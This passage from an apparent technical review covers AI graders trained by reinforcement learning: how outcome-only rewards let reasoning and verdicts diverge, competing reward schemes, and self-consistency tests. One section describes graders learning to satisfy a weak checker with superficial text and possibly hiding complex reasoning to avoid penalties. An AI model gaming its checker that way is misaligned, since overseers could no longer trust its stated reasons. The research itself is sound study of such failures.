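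On 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one grader had got wrong, the share of correct verdicts with the right reason ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages and their error ranges are consistent with 4 of 9 cases and 11 of 12, which are too few to rank the graders.

The harder pairs show the danger of looking only at correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave the right reason in 75% of the correct verdicts in its sample, apparently three out of four. But its verdict was correct on only about 27% of the harder pairs, so Li and colleagues estimate that it got both the verdict and the reason right about 20% of the time. Their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 77%.

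## Training graders to give reasons that support their verdicts

RRM-32B often missed the main reason for its correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues list it among the graders produced by outcome-only training. Such training may itself make a grader's reasons worse.

In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to a grader's whole output, so a correct verdict also reinforces the reasoning before it. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to compare answers to questions about images, and frequently saw its reasoning contradict its verdict. For example, its reasoning would favor response 2, but its final answer would be 1. If 1 was correct, the grader still earned the full reward, and training made the same contradiction more likely. They warn that a grader trained this way could come to treat its reasoning as irrelevant, or fill it with repetition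 or noise.

Sometimes a verdict contradicts the rationale by chance and happens to be right, but these lucky slips alone would not make contradictions more common. If the rationale is usually right, random contradictions lose reward more often than they gain it. Contradictions would gain reward on balance only if something else predicted the right verdict better than the rationale does.

Outcome-only training, which rewards a grader only for correct verdicts, can teach it either to follow its rationale or to disregard it. Suppose that the rationale favours the right answer 70% of the time, and that a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, and the shortcut is right in 63% of those. A grader that always follows the shortcut therefore earns more reward than one that always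 follows its rationale, but it contradicts its own rationale 38% of the time. If the two accuracies were reversed, the same training would teach the grader to follow its rationale.

### Drift in models that answer questions

The best measurements come from models that answer questions instead of grading. Three studies tracked how often a model's reasoning failed to support its final answer when the reward depended on the answer and not on the reasoning. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Chinese judicial exams, *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used visual reasoning problems, and *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used questions about images and videos.

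| Study | Test | Inconsistent, earlier | Inconsistent, after outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Legal exam questions | 7% | 31% |
| Jia and colleagues | Five visual benchmarks | 6% | 19% |
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista (images) | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | MMVU (videos) | 17.7% | 20.3% |

In each study a language model judged consistency, so the exact rates depend on that model. Lin and colleagues also count cases milder than outright contradiction. Their exam questions can have several correct options, and much of the increase came from cases where the reasoning accepted several options but the final answer omitted some of them.

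Accuracy rose in the first two studies even as the reasoning got worse. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale, using GPT-5 to label about 719,000 outputs from four models at different stages of training. Inconsistency between reasoning and answers persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was more often the correct one, as the shortcut explanation would predict. In an extreme case, a 2-billion-parameter model answered 51% of a set of visual puzzles correctly, although GPT-5 judged its reasoning inconsistent with the answer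 every time. *CORA* also counts reasoning with no clear conclusion as inconsistent, so this model may have written very little of substance.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a video model called Video-R1. On MMVU, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer. A shortcut that is more accurate than the reasoning can't explain those figures. They suggest that outcome-only training does a different kind of harm, because it penalises sound reasoning whenever the answer is wrong.

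The researchers also gave a model its earlier reasoning again with the answer options in a new order. On MMVU, it gave the same answer 31.4% of the time before outcome-only training and 49.8% afterwards. The test is hard to interpret because reasoning often ends with a phrase like "the answer is (C)", which becomes misleading once the options move. Still, the same training that made the model's reasoning and answers less consistent by another measure made its answers more stable by this one.

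### What outcome-only training does to graders

Most of the evidence on graders concerns the quality of their reasons, not whether those reasons contradict their verdicts. When Wang and colleagues trained a grader on HelpSteer3, rewarding only its verdicts, the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 0.25 to 0.21. On creative writing, which was not the focus of its training, the share fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The proportion of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The grader apparently learned that it could earn the reward without locating a specific error.

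Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on outcomes alone, and neither model's reasons improved much. The training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3 and by about 9 points on each of two other benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by 1 to 2 points on the others. The smaller model's reasons were worse to begin with, so they may have had less room to get worse, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

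### Four ways to reward the same gradings

A simple remedy is a bonus for consistency. Zhang and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, check whether the grader's reasoning matched its verdict. With each term equal to 1 or 0, the reward in R1-Reward is

$$R = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistent}) + 0.5 \times \text{well formatted}$$

Because of the multiplication, a grader gets no reward for consistency when its verdict is wrong. If Zhang and colleagues had added a consistency term instead, a grader could have been rewarded for defending wrong verdicts coherently.

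Wang and colleagues multiply correctness by a measure of how well the grader's reasons match human ones. The measure, average precision, gives more credit for matches near the top of the grader's list. Suppose humans make four complaints and the grader lists four reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match. The precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and dividing the total by four gives 0.69. If the unmatched reason had come first, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.48.

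In R-Align, a method by Lai and colleagues, the grader receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale names the decisive reason in a reference rationale. Otherwise it receives 0. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, and GPT-OSS-120B checked the grader's rationales against them during training.

DeCert, the method of Sun and colleagues, needs no reference rationales. For each pair of answers, the researchers collected three gradings from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and scored the quality of each rationale from 0 to 1. If $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ is the quality score, the total is

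$$\frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

A grading with a correct verdict therefore always ranks above one with a wrong verdict. The researchers first trained the grader to imitate the best gradings. They then used *direct preference optimization*, which raises the probability of a better output relative to a worse one. When all eight gradings had correct verdicts, they paired the one with the best rationale with the one with the worst, provided the gap in quality was large enough. Training on verdicts alone would treat all eight as equally good.

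The table scores the same five cases under each scheme, assuming correct formatting and a checker that makes no mistakes. The first two DeCert scores come from Sun and colleagues' gradings of the light-travel problem described earlier. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Grading | Outcome only | R1-Reward | Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
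| Right verdict, names the decisive error | 1 | 2 | Up to 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | 1 | 2 | Low | 0 | 0.83 |
| Right verdict, rationale favours the other answer | 1 | 1.5 | Low | 0 | About 0.67 |
| Wrong verdict, rationale agrees | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | At most 0.33 |
| Wrong verdict, rationale favours the right answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 |

R1-Reward addresses contradictions between reasons and verdicts but not spurious correctness, because it gives full marks to a correct verdict with bad reasons as long as the two agree. The other methods distinguish correct verdicts with good reasons from correct verdicts with bad ones, and R-Align does so most sharply.

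None of the methods gives credit for good reasoning followed by the wrong verdict, which Huang and colleagues often found in Video-R1. DeCert may even discourage such reasoning, because it gives the lowest possible score to a wrong verdict that contradicts a sound rationale. That output is then likely to become the "worse" one in a training pair, and training makes its sound reasoning less likely along with its wrong verdict.

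The consistency bonus may also affect the verdict less than it seems to. In the earlier shortcut example, when the rationale and the shortcut disagree, a verdict that follows the rationale earns an average of 0.37 × 1.5 = 0.55, formatting aside. A verdict that follows the shortcut earns 0.63 even without the bonus. The grader earns the most, 0.63 × 1.5 = 0.95, by following the shortcut and writing a rationale to match. It would then stop contradicting itself while still basing its verdict on the shortcut.

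### How DeCert scores a rationale

DeCert's quality score combines three parts. *Soundness* measures whether the rationale's claims are true of the answers and follow from one another. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. *Coverage* measures how many of the important differences between the answers appear in the rationale. *Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

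To calculate decision support, DeCert gives each criterion $k$ a weight $\omega_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The comparison on that criterion, $d_k$, runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The verified part of the rationale limits $d_k$ to a range from $L_k$ to $U_k$. If the rationale says nothing about a criterion, the range stays at −1 to 1. With $v = 1$ for a verdict of A and $v = -1$ for B, the minimum support is

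$$B(v) = \min_{L_k \le d_k \le U_k} \; v \sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

and the decision-support score is $(1 + B(v))/2$.

Suppose that accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3. The rationale establishes that A is more accurate by between 0.2 and 0.6, and doesn't mention style. The worst case for A is an accuracy advantage of only 0.2 and a style score of −1:

$$B(A) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.16$$

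The score is 0.42. If the rationale had also established that the answers tie on style, the minimum would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the score 0.57. A verdict of B with the original rationale would have a minimum of −0.72 and a score of 0.14. A score above 0.5 means the verdict follows no matter how the remaining uncertainty is resolved.

This rule penalizes graders for not discussing criteria, sometimes too heavily. For general questions, Sun and colleagues gave correctness a weight of only 0.30. A rationale that proves a decisive factual error in B and discusses nothing else would have a minimum support of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, for a score of 0.30. A sensible person might consider that error enough to justify the verdict. The score therefore encourages graders to discuss every criterion, even though their instructions allow them to omit those that don't matter.

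The overall quality score is the cube root of coverage, soundness and decision support multiplied together, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. To test the scores, Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 gradings and counted how often each score fell noticeably. When they reversed the verdict but left the rationale alone, decision support detected 95.5% of the changes, coverage 7.0% and soundness 1.0%. Soundness detected 90.5% of invented evidence. Missing issues were the hardest to detect, and even the overall score caught only 67.4% of them. The overall score also fell for 16.5% to 20.5% of the gradings after harmless additions.

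Coverage has a weaker basis than the other two parts. It relies on GPT-4o-mini to list the important issues for each pair without seeing any rationale. On 500 pairs with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the reference issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a reference. DeCert avoids needing reference reasons partly by using this rough list instead.

### Results

R1-Reward reached 71.9% accuracy on VL Reward-Bench, compared with 65.8% for the best earlier open model. On Multimodal Reward Bench it scored 82.2%, about 10 points above the best competitor. It's unclear how much the consistency bonus contributed, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and the data. When they removed the bonus, they saw serious hallucinations and struggled to get stable evaluation results.

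Lin and colleagues tested a similar reward more directly. Their training first encouraged the model to discuss each option separately, then rewarded correct answers and consistent reasoning. The share of consistent outputs rose from 69.3% with outcome-only training to 93.8% on legal questions, and from 81.3% to 89.3% on medical ones. Raw accuracy fell by 2.2 points in law and 1.3 in medicine, as expected if the models had given up some shortcuts that were often right. A further change, which recombined easy questions into harder ones, recovered the lost accuracy in medicine but not in law.

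Cao and colleagues tested the effect of adding a consistency reward with four models on five benchmarks. Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15. All three increases in inconsistency were in models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may not write enough meaningful reasoning for the reward to work on.

For the three methods that judge the reasons themselves, the main results against outcome-only training are these:

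| Method | Measure | Outcome only | Reasons rewarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | Accuracy, average of two benchmarks | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30B | Accuracy, average of two benchmarks | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 0.17 | 0.25 |
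| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| DeCert, Llama 8B | Accuracy, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| DeCert, Qwen 8B | Accuracy, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |

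Accuracy improves by anywhere from almost nothing to 6 points, and the reasons improve much more. Some of that improvement is expected because Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues measure nearly the same thing that they reward. The creative-writing test is more demanding, and on it the untrained model already recovered 0.24 of the human reasons, so rewarding reasons mostly prevented the decline caused by training on outcomes alone.

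Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The grader then gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. A grader can learn to give good reasons without learning to give a verdict that matches them, and vice versa.

Training also improved DeCert's reasons when Sun and colleagues compared them with human reasons, which the model never saw during training. Average precision was 0.206 for the untrained model, 0.221 after training without the pairs of all-correct gradings, and 0.262 after training with them. The share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

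A grader with better reasons may also depend less on the order of the answers. Before training, the Llama grader picked the right answer in both orders in 45.2% of HelpSteer3 cases. DeCert raised this to 60.0%, and raised the Qwen grader's rate from 53.6% to 62.9%. None of DeCert's training pairs used reversed answers. Sun and colleagues also tested Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter grader, which started from the same Qwen model and scored 56.7%.

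Those gains are relative to untrained models, so they include the benefit of learning from correct verdicts and from GPT-4o's gradings. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Sun and colleagues added the all-correct pairs to outcome-only training. The share of cases the grader judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The result depends heavily on how the quality score combines its three parts. With a simple average instead of the cube root, the RM-Bench figure was 43.0%, below the 46.7% from outcome-only training.

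Jia and colleagues likewise compared correct outputs with one another. They had a model rank all the correct answers to a question by the quality of their reasoning and shifted reward towards the best. Ranking led to higher accuracy (55.9%) and a higher share of answers that were both correct and consistent (54.7%) than outcome-only training. Scoring each output separately gave 53.8% and 52.3%. The rankings also varied less than the separate scores when the researchers repeated them, perhaps because it is easier to say which of two rationales is better than to score one.

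### Effects on the models that graders train

Wang and colleagues used their 30-billion-parameter graders to train another model, then tested it on Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the model scored 62.0% when trained with the outcome-only grader and 69.1% when trained with the grader that had also learned from human reasons. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

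Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B with six different graders and averaged the results over eight tests. The original model scored 53.9.

| Size of grader | Untrained | Outcome only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training had almost no effect on a grader's usefulness, although it raised the larger grader's accuracy. R-Align scored about 2 points higher than outcome-only training at both sizes. With the 8-billion-parameter grader, R-Align did better on six tests but worse on instruction following (26.9 against 30.3) and on a test of long conversations (51.7 against 55.0). The largest gain, 6.4 points, was on Arena-Hard, where an AI grader also assigns the scores, so some of that gain could reflect a style that AI graders rate highly.

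Sun and colleagues tested DeCert only as a grader and did not use it to train another model.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

All of these methods rely on a model to check the rationale, so a grader could learn to write text that merely looks supportive. A weak checker makes this easier. Lin and colleagues measured how many inconsistencies Qwen2.5 models of different sizes could detect, using the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the reference. The 0.5-billion-parameter model detected 21%, the 1.5-billion model 40%, and the 7-billion model 94%.

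In R1-Reward's formula, the grader's reward drops by 0.5 when the checker catches a contradiction. A grader that contradicts itself on a correct verdict therefore loses 0.47 on average if the checker catches 94% of contradictions, but only 0.20 if it catches 40%. When Lin and colleagues trained a model with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the model's reasoning became simpler and more superficial.

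Even with the 7-billion-parameter checker, responses became much shorter and discussed the options only in general terms when Lin and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, which encourages the model to judge each option explicitly. They think the model learned that simple reasoning was safer, and that it may even have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties. The shorter responses fit the first explanation, but it is harder to establish from the output alone that the model hid its reasoning.

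A grader may be able to pass a consistency check like R1-Reward's just by ending its reasoning with "Response 1 is better" before answering 1, however poor the preceding analysis. Checking the reasons against a reference makes this harder, because a general statement earns no credit. But Wang and colleagues set no limit on the number of reasons during training, and average precision doesn't fall when unmatched reasons come last. A grader could therefore add speculative complaints to the end of its list without lowering its score, and any that matched could raise it.

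Evaluating with a different checker can expose some of this gaming. Lai and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B but measured spurious correctness with Gemini 3 Pro, so their improvement can't come only from exploiting quirks of the training checker. But Gemini also wrote the references, so the grader may have learned which reasons Gemini tends to produce.

DeCert gives the grader less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the checks than reinforcement learning would. In reinforcement learning, a grader keeps producing new text and is trained on whatever earns a reward, while Sun and colleagues scored a fixed set of gradings once and trained on the results. The grader can still learn any features that the checks overrate in that set.

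Sun and colleagues also tested whether the rationales respond to evidence. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the grader's assessment of that issue changed too. With DeCert, the Llama grader's assessment changed 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and the Qwen grader's 93.4% of the time, up from 87.2%. Text written only to pass a check would probably not track the answers this closely, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish faithfulness.

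## Checking a grader against itself

An auditor looks for problems within a single grading. Another approach is to have the grader judge the same answers more than once and see whether its verdicts agree. This agreement is called *self-consistency*, and measuring it takes extra calls to the grader but no second model or human labels. There are three common checks:

| Check | Held fixed | Changed | What disagreement suggests | Extra calls |
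|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The whole prompt and all settings | Nothing | Randomness | One per repetition |
| Swap | The question, answers and instructions | The order of the answers | An effect of position, or randomness | One per pair |
| Format | The question and answers | Separate scores or a direct comparison | Coarse or uneven scoring, an effect of position, or randomness | One score per answer |

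Randomness can cause disagreement in every check, so a swap or format result means little without a repeat rate to compare it with. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this comparison for a related check, rewording the prompt. For each of 25 graders, it compares agreement across different wordings with agreement across repeats of the same prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with ordered scores and by at most 0.057 on the others.

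### Repeating the same grading

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. The benchmarks included SummaC, where the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, and MT-Bench, where they judged which of two conversations was better or whether they tied. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured self-consistency with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

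| Grader | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Its alpha of 0.56 was not much higher than the 0.48 between different human judges.

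Taking the majority verdict improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy, but their evidence is weak. The drops were at most 0.7 points, and none exceeded the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict on that pair. This rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%.

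These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so the results mix the repeat check with the swap check. The majority verdict can be wrong, although Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as "incorrect outcomes".

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times, at temperature zero and with identical inputs. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of the prompts, and two runs disagreed on 6.4% of prompts on average. The same model won overall in every run, so the changes in individual verdicts largely cancelled out.

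Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Suppose a grader picks answer A in four out of five runs. Its instability is 20% by Yagubyan's measure, but two of those runs chosen at random disagree 40% of the time, and a unanimity test counts the item as a failure.

When a grader marks the same answers more than once, most changes in its verdicts are probably on close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five passes with Jev, a specialised model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In the main tests on chemistry answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and every change was on an item with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a language-model grader in the same study, changed 11 of 82 verdicts when it graded the same items twice.

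### Swapping the answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts differ on which answer is better or whether they tie.

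Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of 13 graders. It was unstable on 7.2% of pairs in the easy version and 25.0% in the hard one, while Llama 3.1 8B was unstable on 22.1% and 57.3%. Human judges were also inconsistent, on 14.5% and 33.2% of pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreements between people.

Sampling noise seems to explain little of the instability. Raising Qwen3-4B's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 left its rate on the hard version at about 38%. Feng and colleagues suspect that graders apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a grader write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, instability fell by 16%.

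The swap check doubles the number of comparisons. Six answers make 15 pairs, so SAGE needs 30 comparisons per question and 19,500 in total. Feng and colleagues still put the cost at under 7 dollars with an inexpensive model.

### Comparing scores with direct comparisons

A grader may give one answer a higher score and then prefer the other when it sees both. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, call this *score-comparison inconsistency*. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two answers, and let $C$ be 1 if the grader prefers $x$ in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 for a tie. The results conflict when

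$$(S_x > S_y \text{ and } C \le 0) \;\text{ or }\; (S_x < S_y \text{ and } C \ge 0) \;\text{ or }\; (S_x = S_y \text{ and } C \ne 0)$$

A grader's scores conflict with its direct comparison if it scores $x$ at 4 out of 5 and $y$ at 3 but prefers $y$. They also conflict if it scores both at 4 but prefers $x$. The second conflict may be harmless, since $x$ could be slightly better and the scale too coarse to show it.

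The remedy in *TrustJudge* is to score on a 100-point scale and use the mean of the possible scores, as described earlier, instead of the printed score. For direct comparisons, it adds each outcome's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the grader gives $x$ 80%, $y$ 15% and a tie 5% in one order, and 40%, 55% and 5% in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts are opposite. The totals are 1.20 for $x$, 0.70 for $y$ and 0.10 for a tie, so *TrustJudge* picks $x$.

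Conflicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, and from 27.95% to 22.60% with GPT-4o. Weighting scores by their probabilities, as the older G-Eval method does, had already cut Llama's rate to 15.77%, so the newer refinements contributed less than a percentage point of its improvement. Some of the reduction is automatic, because finely graded averages rarely tie. But accuracy in direct comparisons also rose, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o.

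The scoring remedy needs no extra calls, but it needs access to token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also doesn't make a poor grader reliable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs before the remedy and 49.28% after it. Llama 3.1 8B had conflicts on 29.73% without the remedy.

Feng and colleagues found the same problem in SAGE. They averaged two separate scores for each answer and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, it did 77.7% of the time in the easy version and 41.5% in the hard one. Equal scores apparently count as failures, which would explain how rates can fall below 50%.

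### When graders must answer without explaining

The graders in SAGE normally wrote an explanation before their verdict. Feng and colleagues also told them to give the verdict alone. In the easy version, this made 10 of the 13 graders less stable when the answers changed places. The results in the hard version were more mixed:

| Grader | Unstable after swap, explaining | Unstable after swap, verdict only | Scores match comparisons, explaining | Scores match comparisons, verdict only |
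|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% | 32.5% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% | 28.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 62.5% | 40.3% | 31.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weak models need to explain themselves to stay consistent, while some strong ones do as well or better without explaining. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern, but some other models don't. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, became more consistent without explanations, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed, even though the larger Qwen3-30B became much less consistent.

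Gemini 2.5 Pro's stability is also hard to interpret because it is a reasoning model and may still have reasoned before giving its verdict. DeepSeek-V3's improvement is more informative. It may have improved because a freshly written explanation can push the verdict either way when two answers are close.

### Why self-consistency is not accuracy

A grader that always picks the first answer will pass every repeat check and fail every swap check. A grader that always picks the longer answer will pass both, and may also pass the format check if it gives longer answers higher scores.

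*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on about 541,000 judgments, at temperature zero and with built-in reasoning mostly suppressed. The table shows some of its results on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

| Grader | Repeat agreement (alpha) | Verdict changed after swap | Agreement with reference (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
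| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally repeatable, but Gemini was far more accurate. MiniMax M2.7 was among the least repeatable graders but was still much more accurate than Qwen. On MT-Bench, Qwen had both the highest repeat agreement (0.992) and the strongest position bias. The share of its verdicts that favoured the first answer was 19 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only other grader with repeat agreement above 0.95 and a bias of more than 10 points.

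Across the 17 graders with published figures for all three JudgeBench measures, kappa has a correlation of only 0.32 with repeat agreement, but −0.89 with the rate at which verdicts change after the answers are swapped. Part of the second correlation is unavoidable, because two opposite verdicts can't both be right if only one answer is correct. A grader that changes its verdict on 36.7% of pairs must therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time, averaged over both orders. A grader that rarely changes its verdict can still be wrong often.

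Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with human labels on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Much of this gap probably comes from how graders handle ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties and kappa apparently includes them. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain most of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51, but if chance agreement were one third, as they assume, its kappa would be 0.77.

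### Separating the grader from the answers

Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a student's ability from imperfect exam results. Here the hidden quantity is the quality of an answer, $\theta_j$, as the grader perceives it. The probability that answer $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ with prompt version $p$ is

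$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which this probability reaches 50%, and the slope $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply it rises with quality. If the slope is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, an answer with quality 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a rewording moves the threshold to 1, the same answer's chance falls to 27%.

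Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven graders, making small changes to the prompt such as a typo, an extra line break or a paraphrase. They measured how much the scores varied between prompts, with a limit of 0.10, and what share of the variation in estimated quality was signal rather than estimation noise, with a minimum of 0.70. For factual consistency in summaries, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout passed both tests. GPT-4o-mini passed on signal share, at 0.88, but its prompt variation was 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on prompt variation, at 0.07, but its signal share was 0.55.

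In a separate test on chat responses, a more detailed rubric reduced prompt variation for all seven graders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it for five of them but doubled it for GPT-4o-mini. Five- and seven-point scales raised the signal share to at least 0.90 for every grader.

A grader can have a high signal share and still measure the wrong thing. On one image-quality task, all seven graders had signal shares between 0.83 and 0.96. But Choi and colleagues report correlations with human ratings of about zero on the image tasks, so the graders were reliably measuring something other than what the people had rated.

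### Repeated contradictions and coherent disagreements

Self-consistency checks normally compare only verdicts, so they can miss a contradiction within each output. In the shopping problem, a grader might write in all ten runs that the total should be 280 dollars, not 295, yet give the verdict "correct" every time, so its verdicts would agree perfectly. Another grader might add the numbers correctly in half its runs and get 295 in the rest, and give the verdict that matches its sum each time. An auditor would find no contradiction within any run, but the grader would give opposite verdicts on the same solution.

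For a grader that writes its rationale first, the variation between runs has two parts. Let $v$ be 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. For a fixed input,

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \operatorname{Var}_r\big(E[v \mid r]\big) + E_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid r)\big]$$

The first term comes from writing different rationales, and the second from giving different verdicts after the same rationale. Suppose, as in the earlier example of averaging, that 70% of rationales favour A, 30% favour B, and the verdict follows the rationale 98% of the time. The total variance is 0.213. Differences between rationales contribute 0.194, and verdicts that don't follow their rationales contribute 0.020. Researchers could separate the two by keeping a rationale fixed and regenerating only the verdict, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole grading. But if a grader gives the same verdict every time,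 both terms are zero, even if that verdict contradicts its rationale.

The reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports this in graders that checked whether instructions were followed. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable across repeated runs, but the evidence they cited varied widely. For one simple check, the reasoning was only 71.9% stable. Some variation is harmless, since an answer can have several faults that each justify rejecting it.

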